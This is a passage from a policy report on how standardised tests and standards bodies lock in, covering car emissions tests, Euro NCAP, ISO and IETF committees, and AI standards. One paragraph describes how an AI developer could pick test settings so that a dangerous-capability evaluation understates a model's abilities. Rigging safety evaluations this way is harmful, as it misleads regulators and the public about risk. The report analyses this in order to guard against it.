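Official emissions fell by 51 grams per kilometre over the whole period, but emissions on the road fell by only 19, so more than 60% of the official improvement appeared only in laboratory tests.

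People who log their fuel use may not be typical drivers. But a German survey with a representative sample gave similar results, and a constant bias would not make the gap grow. Tietge and colleagues also reject changes in driving behaviour and biofuels as explanations for the growth.

Most of the growth seems to have come from manufacturers adapting to the test. Before a test, the laboratory must set the rolling road to imitate the air resistance and friction that the car would meet outside. Manufacturers supplied these settings, and independent organisations measured higher resistance than the manufacturers had reported. Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that these settings account for over a third of the gap, and another that tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory procedure account for more than half.

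Some of the gap had more innocent causes, such as the air conditioning being off during the test. But the gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, as one would expect if engineers were designing for the test.

Manufacturers could widen the CO2 gap largely by exploiting loopholes, whereas Volkswagen committed fraud by using software that detected a test for other pollutants and reduced those emissions only while the test lasted. A company that reported realistic CO2 figures would have had to spend more than its competitors to meet the same target.

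The timing also suggests that the targets mattered. The gap in the table grew by 6 percentage points between 2001 and 2007, and by 24 points in the next eight years, when manufacturers were preparing for binding limits or already subject to them. The gap then levelled off. The industry had met its 2015 target two years early, so it was under less pressure, and it may also have run out of loopholes.

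AI developers could exploit a fixed test in a similar way if a standard let them choose the tools, prompts and token budget for a test of dangerous abilities, much like the rolling-road settings in a car emissions test. A developer could pick values that keep its model's score low without breaking any rule or making the model safer. An independent laboratory would need to repeat the test with its own settings to detect this.

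### From NEDC to WLTP

In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) reported that the gap between cars' official CO2 emissions, measured on the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), and their real-world emissions had grown from 7% in 2001 to 21% in 2010. The Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) replaced the NEDC for new types of car in September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later. The last cars with NEDC approval were registered in 2019.

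The EU's targets and many countries' car taxes depended on the official figures, which probably made the old test harder to replace, because a more realistic test would raise the figures and disrupt both. One way to avoid this is to convert results between the tests. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024) uses a factor of 1.21 to convert WLTP results into NEDC equivalents. The European cycle's weaknesses could also affect policy well beyond Europe, since a comparison by ICCT (2017) lists it as China's test too.

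The new test was a clear improvement. In an ICCT report, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) used Spritmonitor data to compare the two tests for cars registered in 2018. The average gap was 30% with NEDC figures and about 8% with WLTP figures. ICCT had been too pessimistic in a 2016 fact sheet, which predicted that the gap would still be about 30% in 2020 if the new test arrived on time.

But the gap has begun to grow again. For cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, it was around 12% in 2023, according to Spritmonitor data. On-board fuel meters, which all new cars of this kind have had to carry since 2021, show a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. The Spritmonitor figure is probably lower largely because the website misses most company cars.

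The gap between real and official emissions is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which drivers can charge from a socket. Their real emissions were 265% above the official figure in 2021 and 401% above it, or about five times as high, in 2023. The main reason is an assumption about how much of the time people drive them on electricity. Regulators have planned a correction, but Öko-Institut (2025), a German research institute, notes that some people have proposed suspending it. The proposal shows that even an obviously wrong number in a test can gain defenders once products depend on it.

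These errors weaken the policy that the test is meant to support. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of cars other than zero-emission ones fell by 16%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that their emissions on the road fell by 1%. Replacing the test helped but did not remove the incentive to understate emissions in official figures.

EU law requires the European Commission to assess by 2026 whether it could use the fuel meters in cars to adjust each manufacturer's results for real-world performance from 2030. With that adjustment, a company would gain little from doing well only in the laboratory. Díaz and colleagues think that a correction could start as early as 2027.

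AI regulators could similarly compare test results with records of incidents and misuse. The comparison would be much less precise, because every car burns fuel on every trip, whereas serious AI accidents may be rare.

### Euro NCAP's scheduled changes

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) tests the safety of new cars and awards them up to five stars. Unlike an emissions test, the rating is not required to sell a car. In 2026, the programme introduced its largest revision since it adopted an overall rating in 2009. Euro NCAP (2025) says it will now update its test protocols every three years.

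Manufacturers know well in advance that the tests will change. Euro NCAP published a roadmap to 2030 in November 2022, and *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* describes work already under way on the 2029 protocols. Australia and New Zealand's programme has developed its rules jointly with Euro NCAP, and Smy describes them in *2026 ANCAP safety protocols are here* as "locked in for the next three years". This kind of lock is useful because manufacturers can plan around a stable test without expecting it to last forever.

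Since 2022, EU law has required new types of car to have a system that helps drivers keep to the speed limit. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026), the 2026 changes mean that Euro NCAP will check whether this system identifies speed limits correctly on real roads as well as on a test track. NEDC never included tests on real roads. The law can set a minimum that changes slowly while a voluntary rating goes further.

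One drawback of changing the tests is that ratings from different years are hard to compare. A car that earned five stars in 2020 passed different tests from one that earned five stars in 2026, so buyers have to check the date of a rating. Euro NCAP accepts this, but a regulator with targets that run over many years might not.

A regular schedule does not prove that each new test is better. The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* reports that the first two cars to face the 2026 rules, the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT, both received five stars. Two results can't show whether the advance notice led their makers to build safer cars, as the scheme intends, or whether the new tests are still too easy for good cars.

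### What kept the old tests in use

The table below counts from the public demonstration in 2007 for Dual_EC and from ICCT's 2012 report for NEDC, although some specialists knew of problems earlier.

| Case | From known flaw to replacement | Who could force a change | What held the old version in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria recognition rules | 2 years from the members' shared plan, longer from the first complaints | Member governments together | Existing certificates and the need for broad agreement |
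| Dual_EC in NIST's standard | Nearly 8 years | NIST | Certification rules, existing products and trust in the NSA |
| NEDC | 5 years until WLTP began, about 8 until it covered all new cars | EU lawmakers | Targets and taxes tied to its results, and manufacturers' gains from loopholes |
| Euro NCAP | Scheduled updates every 3 years | Euro NCAP | Little beyond its own timetable |

More than two dozen governments revised the Common Criteria agreement in about two years. Surprisingly, NIST took longer to change its standard, even though it could do so without asking other countries. Having a single decision-maker does not help much if it sees no reason to act. The governments had grown dissatisfied with evaluations that they themselves relied on, whereas NIST heard few complaints from users of Dual_EC because their software appeared to work.

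Network effects mattered mainly for Common Criteria. Legal and certification rules did more to preserve NEDC and Dual_EC, and the authorities that wrote those rules could have changed them sooner. A legal advantage for one test may be easier to remove than a network effect, as the economic models imply, but it still took independent fuel records to discredit NEDC and leaked intelligence documents to get Dual_EC withdrawn. Since an AI regulator can't rely on leaks, it would probably need its own source of evidence about whether a test still works.

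NEDC and Dual_EC show that it can take years to replace a standard after a serious flaw is discovered, even when a better option is available. They are well known because they failed, so they cannot show how often standardised tests go wrong, and neither can the telecom contests.

Euro NCAP avoids some of that delay by scheduling its next revision before anyone has proved the current test inadequate. Its three-year interval may suit cars, which take a long time to design, but AI hacking tasks would need a much shorter one.

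## Statistical studies of committees and certified management standards

To learn how standards perform outside the famous cases, researchers have had to collect large-scale statistics, such as the number of days committees take to agree or the number of injuries at workplaces with and without a certificate. These statistics can mislead because committees choose which technologies to endorse and firms choose whether to seek a certificate, so the endorsed technologies and certified firms may have been better to begin with.

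### Company participation and delay in the IETF

The IETF started in 1986 with mostly academic and government researchers. Companies joined as the internet became a business, and their share of participants rose from about 50% in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) tested whether this shift slowed agreement, using 2,601 drafts that working groups considered between 1993 and 2003. The drafts that became standards took 774 days on average, just over two years.

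If commercial groups take longer than academic ones to agree on standards, the reason may simply be that commercially important problems are harder. To account for this, Simcoe compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes but does not endorse. These documents go through the same review, often in the same group, but nobody has much to gain by blocking them. If company participation delays standards but not the unendorsed documents, technical difficulty is unlikely to be the cause.

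Simcoe measured company participation from the email addresses on each group's mailing list and called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each extra percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to an unendorsed document, so a rise of 30 points added 234 days, or nearly eight months.

The main threat to this estimate is that authors who meet fierce opposition can give up on endorsement and publish anyway, which moves the most contentious drafts into the comparison group. Simcoe corrected for this by counting words such as "MUST" in the first version of each draft, a sign that its authors meant to write a standard. The size of the effect depends on the method, but its direction does not:

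| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point |
|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 |
| Documents from the same working group | 5.4 |
| Corrected for drafts that change track | 12.3 |
| Standards alone, without the unendorsed documents | 4.2 |

Some of the delay may have been worthwhile. In Simcoe's model, members keep improving their proposals while they argue, so a committee should continue until the likely gain from another round is no longer worth the delay. It goes on too long only if the winner gets a private benefit and has no easy way to compensate the losers. In line with this, drafts with academic or non-profit authors took about five extra months. Simcoe suggests that such authors have little to trade, since they can't offer a patent licence or support for a rival's proposal in another committee. They may also be less willing to compromise.

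About eight months passed between AISI's results on The Last Ones and its results on Zero Energy. If a committee on hacking tests followed the IETF's pattern, a growing company presence could delay its standard by about that long, or one generation of tests, on top of the two years that an average standard took anyway. The delay might be longer, because developers need a common safety test less than IETF members needed common protocols. A rule on reporting results should be less contentious than a pass mark that some companies' models would miss.

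### Do standards bodies pick winners or make them?

Slow agreement would matter less if endorsement had little effect. Rysman and Simcoe's *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard Setting Organizations* examines 724 American patents that companies had disclosed to the IETF, the ITU, the IEEE or ANSI because a proposed standard might depend on them. It measures each patent's importance by citations from later patents.

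Before they were disclosed to standards bodies, the patents already received about twice as many citations as an average patent from the same field and year. After disclosure, their citation rate rose by 19%, or by 47% if the two years just before disclosure are excluded from the baseline. Compared directly with ordinary patents, about 80% of the difference in citations reflected which patents came before the standards bodies, and the other 20% came with disclosure.

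It is hard to be sure that the standards bodies caused the increase, because citations began to rise about two years before disclosure. News of the patents may have spread from the committees before the formal disclosure letters arrived, or the bodies may have chosen technologies that were just becoming popular. Rysman and Simcoe found no relative increase in the three years before the rise began, which favours the first explanation without proving it. Their data also record disclosures rather than outcomes, so some of the patents belonged to proposals that failed.

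These patents also stayed in use longer. Their citations came an average of 5.0 years after grant, compared with 4.2 years for ordinary patents. Lock-in would produce a difference like this, but so would a committee that was good at choosing technologies of lasting value.

If the same proportions held for AI tests, a standards body would mostly endorse tests that were already prominent and make them somewhat more prominent. That is reassuring if tests become prominent by catching dangerous models, but less so if developers popularized them because they were cheap to run. The estimates also come from voluntary standards, and a legal presumption of conformity could easily have a much larger effect than endorsement alone.

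### How certificates spread between countries

ISO 9001, part of the ISO 9000 family, is a management-system standard for quality. A firm documents how it handles activities such as purchasing, production and inspection. An outside auditor, called a registrar, then checks the documents and whether the firm follows them. The certificate typically lasts three years, with regular audits in between. In 1996, certification cost a firm about $187,000 on average.

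The ISO 9000 family grew out of a 1979 British standard. When registrars issued the first ISO 9000 certificates in 1987, British firms already held about 6,000 certificates for the older standard. In September 1993 they held 60% of the world's ISO 9000 certificates. By December 1998 their share had fallen to 22%, because firms in other countries had also become certified. China, for example, went from 35 certificates to 8,245.

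*Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) studied the spread of ISO 9000 certificates in 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. It related the number of certificates in each country to conditions there a year earlier, while allowing for lasting differences between countries. To measure the influence of trading partners, it multiplied each partner's certificates by the square of that partner's share of the country's trade. A sole partner's certificates would therefore count in full, while if trade were split evenly among a hundred partners, each partner's certificates would count for one ten-thousandth of their number.

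Their coefficients convert roughly as follows:

| A 10% increase in | Goes with this many more certificates |
|---|---|
| Certificates held by trading partners, weighted as above | 7% |
| Government spending as a share of the economy | 5% |
| Foreign companies' investment as a share of the economy | 4% |
| Certificates held by countries that trade in similar goods | 1% |

Government agencies in many countries required certificates from their contractors, which may explain the second row. But the measure is crude because it includes spending on schools and hospitals. Technical knowledge, measured by publications on quality and engineering, made no clear difference in the main analysis but did in two alternative versions.

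The data begin six years after the first certificates, so they can't show what started the process. They also can't separate a customer's demands from simple imitation. *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* describes the route that anecdotes suggest, in which European firms obtained certificates and then demanded them from suppliers abroad, after which other firms in the suppliers' countries followed.

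ISO 14001, which applies the same approach to environmental management, appeared in 1996 and seems to have spread in a similar way. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, examined 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged adoption when a country's main export markets had already adopted the standard. Trade can therefore spread stricter practices as well as laxer ones, depending on who the customers are. Studies of individual exporting firms need more caution, because Liston-Heyes and Heyes (2023), in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, pooled the published research and found substantial publication bias.

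ISO 9000 standards spread without proof that they worked. By the end of 1999, registrars had issued more than 400,000 certificates in 158 countries and territories, while the research that Guler and colleagues reviewed was still divided over whether certification improved quality, sales or customer satisfaction. A supplier whose biggest customer wants a certificate has good reason to get one whether or not it brings those improvements. The same kind of network effect could keep a poor AI standard in place.

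### Are certified workplaces safer?

OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, is the closest of these older standards to AI safety. Like the others, it requires procedures but sets no limit on the number of accidents. Researchers have compared certified and uncertified workplaces in several countries, and their results seem to conflict.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined American certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government injury data, matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, and compared how their injury numbers changed. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) followed Danish workplaces through national registers. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral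 and colleagues, 2019) used a Spanish government survey based on interviews with managers.

| Study | Sample | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | American workplaces, about 300 of them certified | Certification cut injury and illness cases by 20% | Certified firms may have been improving anyway |
| Dyreborg and colleagues | 805 certified Danish workplaces and 12,297 others | Severe accidents 14% lower two years before certification and 15% lower three years after | Improvements made during preparation may count as earlier differences |
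| Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues | 5,147 Spanish firms, 1,898 of them certified | No significant difference in minor or serious accidents; more deaths at certified firms | A snapshot of firms in very different industries |

In the Spanish figures, certified firms had 0.59 deaths per thousand employees and uncertified firms 0.05. Comparing these rates directly is misleading because certification was more common in dangerous industries, where firms have more need to show that they take safety seriously. The American and Danish studies compared similar workplaces and found that the safer ones were more likely to get certified. These findings are compatible if firms in dangerous industries seek certification more often and the safer firms within each industry seek it first.

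The American and Danish results are harder to reconcile. Firms may improve while they prepare for the audit. Preparing for an ISO 9000 certificate took from nine months to over two years, so some Danish workplaces could have started two years before certification, but probably most had not. That suggests selection in Denmark. In the United States, employers supply the government's injury figures, so changes in how firms recorded injuries after certification could also distort the result.

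The British Standards Institution (BSI), which published OHSAS 18001 and also sells certification, announced that the American research was able to "conclusively prove" the benefits of such a standard. A fairer reading is that buyers can learn something about a workplace from its safety certificate, while the evidence that getting certified makes the workplace safer is promising but mixed.

Averages also hide a difference between firms that carry out a standard and firms that merely hold the certificate. Plants certified to ISO 14001 did not, as a group, perform significantly better on the environment than uncertified ones. Only those that had implemented the standard thoroughly did. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell how well a plant has implemented the standard. In *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, Potoski and Prakash (2014) found that the effect of ISO 14001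 on pollution also depended on how strict a country's own regulations were.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894

SC 42 has written a standard of the same family for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems. The organisation must decide which of its activities the management system covers, adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible for it. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and also their possible effects on individuals and society, then choose measures to deal with them. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and the reporting of concerns, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. It must then carry out internal audits and management reviews, and correct the problems they find.

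The standard does not specify which dangerous abilities a developer must test for, how to test for them or what result is acceptable. So two companies could hold the same certificate even if one tests its model on a hardened cyber range with a large token budget and the other uses a short quiz.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risks. It adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management guideline, to AI. It recommends that an organisation identify its risks, analyse and evaluate them, treat those it will not accept, and keep monitoring and recording the results. It contains no requirements, so organisations cannot be certified to it. A company can use it to carry out the risk management that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

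Some large companies obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates early. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for a few named services, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. A certificate covers only the activities that the company submitted for audit, so readers need to check its scope. ISO/IEC 42006, the separate standard for the auditors, did not appear until 2025.

The older studies suggest that government contracts and large customers will probably do more to spread AI certificates than proof of effectiveness, and that suppliers to certified companies will probably be the first to come under pressure. Adoption of AI standards was low when Roberts and Ziosi conducted their interviews, but ISO 9000 also had few certificates outside Britain in its early years. The studies also suggest that the first AI developers to get certified were probably already among the more careful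 ones. If so, comparing them with other developers would make certification look more effective than it is.

The record of these standards on lock-in is fairly encouraging. According to Viswanathan and colleagues, ISO 45001, a newer safety standard based on OHSAS 18001, quickly became the world's third most popular management-system standard. Certified firms could evidently switch when the new standard kept much of what they had already built. A future version of ISO/IEC 42001 could probably replace the current one in the same way. The greater danger may be that regulators and customers accept the certificate as a substitute for testing, since it is easy to ask for and the auditors who sell it would have no reason to object.

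Nobody yet knows whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI safer, and the methods used to study OHSAS 18001 may never provide an answer. If certification cut serious AI incidents by 20%, researchers comparing two groups of equal size under the usual statistical conventions would need about 350 incidents among uncertified developers and 280 among certified ones to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Workplace injuries reach those numbers every year, but serious AI incidents may be too rare. Researchers would then have to count minor incidents, and the companies that kept the most honest records could look the least safe.

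## Who controls the bodies: interviews, membership records and voting rules

To replace an AI standard, even one shown to be weak, someone has to propose a new text, write it and get enough countries to vote for it. The voting rules are public, but the membership lists mostly aren't, so the evidence on who has influence comes largely from interviews and from outsiders' attempts to count the people involved.

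### A proposal's path through SC 42

ISO and IEC act on proposals from their members rather than setting their own agenda, and each national delegation has an equal vote, as Fort (2024) explains in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. If the British member wanted SC 42 to write a standard for testing AI models on cyber ranges, its proposal would go through the main stages shown in the table, under ISO and IEC rules. Participating members have agreed to vote, while observing members mainly follow the work.

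| Stage | Who has the most say | What it takes to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The member that writes it | Approval by two-thirds of the participating members that vote, at least five of which must offer experts |
| Working draft | The working group's convenor and the editor | Agreement in the group, usually without a vote |
| Committee draft | The chair and the secretariat | Consensus among national members, as the chair judges it |
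| Enquiry ballot | National members | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final ballot (often skipped) | National members | The same |
| Review, normally every five years | National members | A vote to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard |

Proposing a standard brings more influence than a single vote. A proposal sets the title and scope and usually comes with an outline or a first draft, and everyone else then has to argue for changes. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes a similar advantage on JTC 21. In it, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, says that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so companies that already have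 an internal policy can submit it and "set the frame". If one developer already had a working cyber range, that range and its token budget would be the obvious starting point.

Experts in the working group speak for themselves, not for their countries. The convenor runs the meetings and judges when the group has reached consensus. ISO defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, so the convenor has to decide whose opposition is important and how long it has to last. The editor turns the agreed comments into text, a modest power that goes mostly unchecked because few people will compare a long draft with the minutes line by line.

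The group can also write only about what its members know. James Davenport, who convenes a JTC 21 working group, gives an example in his slides on the European data standard, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. One provision of the AI Act lets developers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The committee left it out of the draft partly because it is a permission, not a requirement, and partly because it lacked the specific knowledge to standardise the provision. Davenport added that help would be welcome.

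ANSI, the American member, holds SC 42's secretariat, which prepares agendas, circulates drafts, organises ballots and nominates the chair. ISO requires a secretariat to set aside its national point of view. The job probably gives more influence over timing than over content, but timing matters when a test can go out of date within months.

### One ballot with numbers

Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating and 25 observing members in SC 42. Suppose 10 of the participating members abstain on the cyber-range standard and the other 35 vote 26 to 9 in favour. Abstentions don't count, so 74% of the votes are in favour, which is more than the two-thirds required. But 25.7% are against, which is over the limit of one-quarter, so the standard fails.

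Countries that aren't participating members can also vote at this stage, but their votes count only towards the limit on the share of votes against. If one observing member votes in favour, that share drops to 9/36, exactly a quarter, and the standard passes.

Abstentions make it easier for an organised minority to block a standard. If the 10 abstainers had all voted in favour, blocking the standard would have taken 12 countries instead of 9. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that members from the Global South often abstained because they took less part in the work. Those members may see abstaining as neutral.

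These thresholds protect countries from standards they strongly oppose, but they also make existing standards harder to replace, because a revised edition has to pass the same ballots as the first. Once a cyber-range standard existed, 9 countries in this example could block a stricter version, and the old text would stay in place while the committee tried again. The usual five-year interval would be less of an obstacle than a determined minority because, as Fort notes, a committee can start a revision whenever it likes.

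### The fast-track routes

Two procedures let a standard skip the drafting stages. In the fast-track procedure, a national member or a recognised partner organisation submits a finished standard straight to the enquiry ballot. In the Publicly Available Specification (PAS) procedure, an approved outside organisation does the same with its own specification. The voting thresholds stay the same, but no ISO working group has debated the text, and national members have only a few months to study it. Roberts and Ziosi warn that this lighter scrutiny creates a risk of corporate capture, where a body meant to serve everyone comes to serve the companies it deals with. They also consider both routes slow relative to the pace of AI development.

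The best-known fight over the fast track was about Office Open XML, Microsoft's file format for documents. Ecma, an industry standards association, submitted a text of more than 6,000 pages to JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42. In September 2007, only 53% of participating members' votes were in favour and 26% of all votes were against, so the format failed both tests. Countries could change their votes after a meeting on their comments, and by the end of March 2008 the format had passed, with 75% in favour and 14% against on the same measures. During the process, the Swedish standards institute annulled its country's vote because one company had voted more than once.

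The first ballot shows that national members can stop a powerful company's text even on the fast track. The second ballot is harder to judge from outside, because some countries may have changed their votes on the merits and others under pressure. Probably few delegations had read the whole document by then.

### What fifty insiders reported

The best evidence on how these committees work comes from Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. They deliberately included people who wrote standards in traditional bodies, people who worked for competing institutions such as industry consortia, and people who used standards in government or business. Interviewing only insiders could have biased the findings, since to some of them, one interviewee said, "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

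A sample like this can reveal problems but doesn't reliably show how common they are. Roberts and Ziosi rarely say how many people raised a point. They also focused on standards for bias in language models, so not everything they found will apply to tests of dangerous abilities.

The interviewees named ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the few international AI standards that companies had begun to use. They said that people felt overwhelmed by the number of competing documents, and that uptake could increase if governments required standards or customers asked for certificates. But language models change constantly, so a certificate for a particular model might lose its value soon after the auditor issued it. Some interviewees therefore thought it better to certify the organisation, which may help explain why management-system standards are ahead of test methods.

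Many interviewees doubted that standards bodies could settle questions of value. Engineers are used to agreeing on how to measure something, but fairness depends on circumstances and on national law. One interviewee cited the American four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. If an employer hired 50% of male applicants and 38% of female ones, the ratio would be 76%, below the threshold. The interviewee said that using a system built to a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the UK.

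Checking whether a model recovered a password hash is much easier than setting a pass mark, because a committee that sets a pass mark has to decide how much risk the public should accept.

One interviewee said AI had the most diverse standards process they had been involved in. But interviewees also said that civil society groups, smaller companies and countries in the Global South were underrepresented, because taking part takes a lot of time and money. One estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to write, so someone who joined at the start of an 18-month project would still be learning the process when it ended.

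Another interviewee said that large technology companies have well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five hours. The numbers are one person's impression, but full-time staff probably do have an advantage, because reading every draft and attending every meeting gives participants more influence.

Some of these companies also place experts in several national committees at once, which lets them try to shape the positions of several countries before a vote. ISO gives each country one vote, no matter how many people a company sends to an international meeting. In the ballot above, a company that persuaded 9 national committees could block a standard that 26 countries supported.

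By contrast, interviewees said that several developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI, were largely absent. These developers had no tradition of taking part and little reason to learn how, since their models work without common standards. This has changed at least in part. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI lists SC 42 among the bodies in which it participates, along with the IETF and several industry groups. It doesn't say there how many people it sends or what they work on, so participation could mean anything from having one employee on a mailing list to holding an editor's post.

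More participants would bring more expertise and viewpoints, but they could also slow the work. Some interviewees complained that efforts to include more people had done so, because new members came irregularly, didn't know the procedures and reopened questions on which the group had almost agreed. Unlike the delay Simcoe found in the IETF, which came from companies' conflicting commercial interests, this delay comes from inexperience, and training could presumably reduce it.

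An older survey suggests that a firm's influence on standards depends on its country's standards system as well as its money. For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European firms about international product standards. European firms tended to learn of proposals earlier and to influence them more successfully. Büthe and Mattli argue that this is because a European country usually has one main standards body that passes information between its firms and ISO, while the United States has many competing ones. The survey predates the AI committees, and it describes ordinary firms better than very large ones, since a multinational with European offices can use the European system too.

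### Who sits on JTC 21

No public list shows which organisations are represented on SC 42, and Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes and drafts standards. Corporate Europe Observatory searched online, mainly on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they were involved in JTC 21, the European committee. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Background | People | Share |
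|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the 54 corporate representatives worked for European companies, usually one per company. Nearly a quarter worked for American companies, which each sent more people. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees on the committee, and Amazon had two. Only four representatives worked for a Chinese company, all at Huawei, and two others had recently left Huawei.

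Chinese companies held about 7% of the corporate seats that the group identified, which doesn't fit the fear that China is taking over AI standards, at least in Europe. On SC 42, China has one vote, like every other participating member, though it can still gain influence through proposals and drafting.

In *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission replied that industry's majority is a "functional feature" of standards, which need technical input from companies. It said that more than 200 experts were registered, that far more people from civil society were taking part than in other product-safety work, and that the Commission funded some of those people.

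The higher total makes the percentages less certain but doesn't refute them. If there were exactly 200 experts, the count missed 57, and the share from business and consulting could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on how many of those 57 worked in either. People who list their committee work on LinkedIn may also differ from those who don't, since consultants have a reason to show it to clients. But the Commission accepts that industry has a majority, so the dispute is mostly about whether that is a problem.

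Neither side could look up the numbers. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attends. The Commission said in January 2025 that it had access to the membership list. That August, according to its later reply to the European Ombudsman, it told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Both statements can be true, because the list identifies experts by national standards body and contact details. The Commission, which will decide whether to give these standards legal effect, apparently had no record of who employed the experts writing them.

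Participants in meetings hear a speaker's name and country, so they may not realise that several speakers work for the same employer. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled employees of one company defending each other's comments from different national delegations. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whom they represent, so even a complete list of employers would leave out some of the interests represented at meetings.

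Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions and opened an inquiry in September 2025. The group wants the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw argue in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that the process works well for product compatibility and basic health and safety, but lacks the public scrutiny and participation that fundamental rights call for.

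The Commission has considerable influence over JTC 21 despite having no vote. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers. It reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025, and it can refuse to give a finished standard legal effect. It has already objected to SC 42's ISO/IEC 42001, arguing that it deals with risks to the organisation, while the AI Act is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A committee full of company experts might well write a standard with that focus, but a standard for managing organisations would probably have it whoever wrote it.

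In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge use documents, events and ten research interviews to study how the Commission steers private standards bodies. They find that it has intervened in exceptional ways on AI, including by taking an active part in working-group discussions. They warn that this could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. The warning is reasonable, but if the Commission did not intervene, a committee with undisclosed membership would decide what counts as an acceptable risk, and the Commission would check only at the end.

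### The Appia Foundation

Companies are also setting up new bodies outside the traditional system. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Appia Foundation to write specifications for assessing AI systems. Its 13 initial members are all businesses, and none is Chinese. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI develop AI models. Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron and Mitsubishi Electric make industrial and electrical equipment, Ericsson builds telephone networks, Arm designs chips and Mastercard handles payments. The other three, Nemko, Naaia and Armilla AI, would sell assessments, compliance software or insurance. Anthropic is not an initial member.

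Appia cannot force anyone to comply. One layer of its specifications will contain requirements and guidance, and another will cover how to assess whether a system meets them. Both layers build on existing standards, such as those of ISO and IEC. An assessor could check a model once, and companies that build products on it could then reuse the evidence. For example, a bank buying a customer-service system based on an OpenAI model would need evidence about both the model and the system, but nobody would have to retest the model for each bank.

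This would avoid a lot of duplicated work. It would also create a network effect, much as mutual recognition does between governments. If the assessment of the model missed a danger, every customer down the chain would inherit the mistake.

Nemko Digital, part of the Norwegian testing company Nemko, says members write the specifications in working groups open to all members. It encourages others to join because what members write in the coming months "will shape how AI conformity works for years". Critics of lock-in warn of the same thing. Nemko may be exaggerating to attract attention, but it evidently expects early choices to last.

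Appia's defenders can point out that it plans to publish its specifications, whereas ISO and IEC charge for most of theirs. OpenAI also argues that shared criteria will help outside assessors produce clearer evidence. Publishing the specifications lets outsiders find mistakes but doesn't give them a vote.

Appia's work could also become an ISO/IEC standard. Appia belongs to the Linux Foundation's Joint Development Foundation, which JTC 1 recognised in 2020 as a submitter under the PAS procedure. Two of the foundation's earlier specifications, OpenChain and SPDX, have since become ISO/IEC standards this way. If Appia took the same route, national members would vote on a finished text that 13 or more companies had already built into their contracts. Rejecting it would then be costly for some of the firms that advise those members.

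### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a second new body, an American-led organisation that would deal directly with the most capable models. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers in the United States. FINRA is private and the industry pays for it, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

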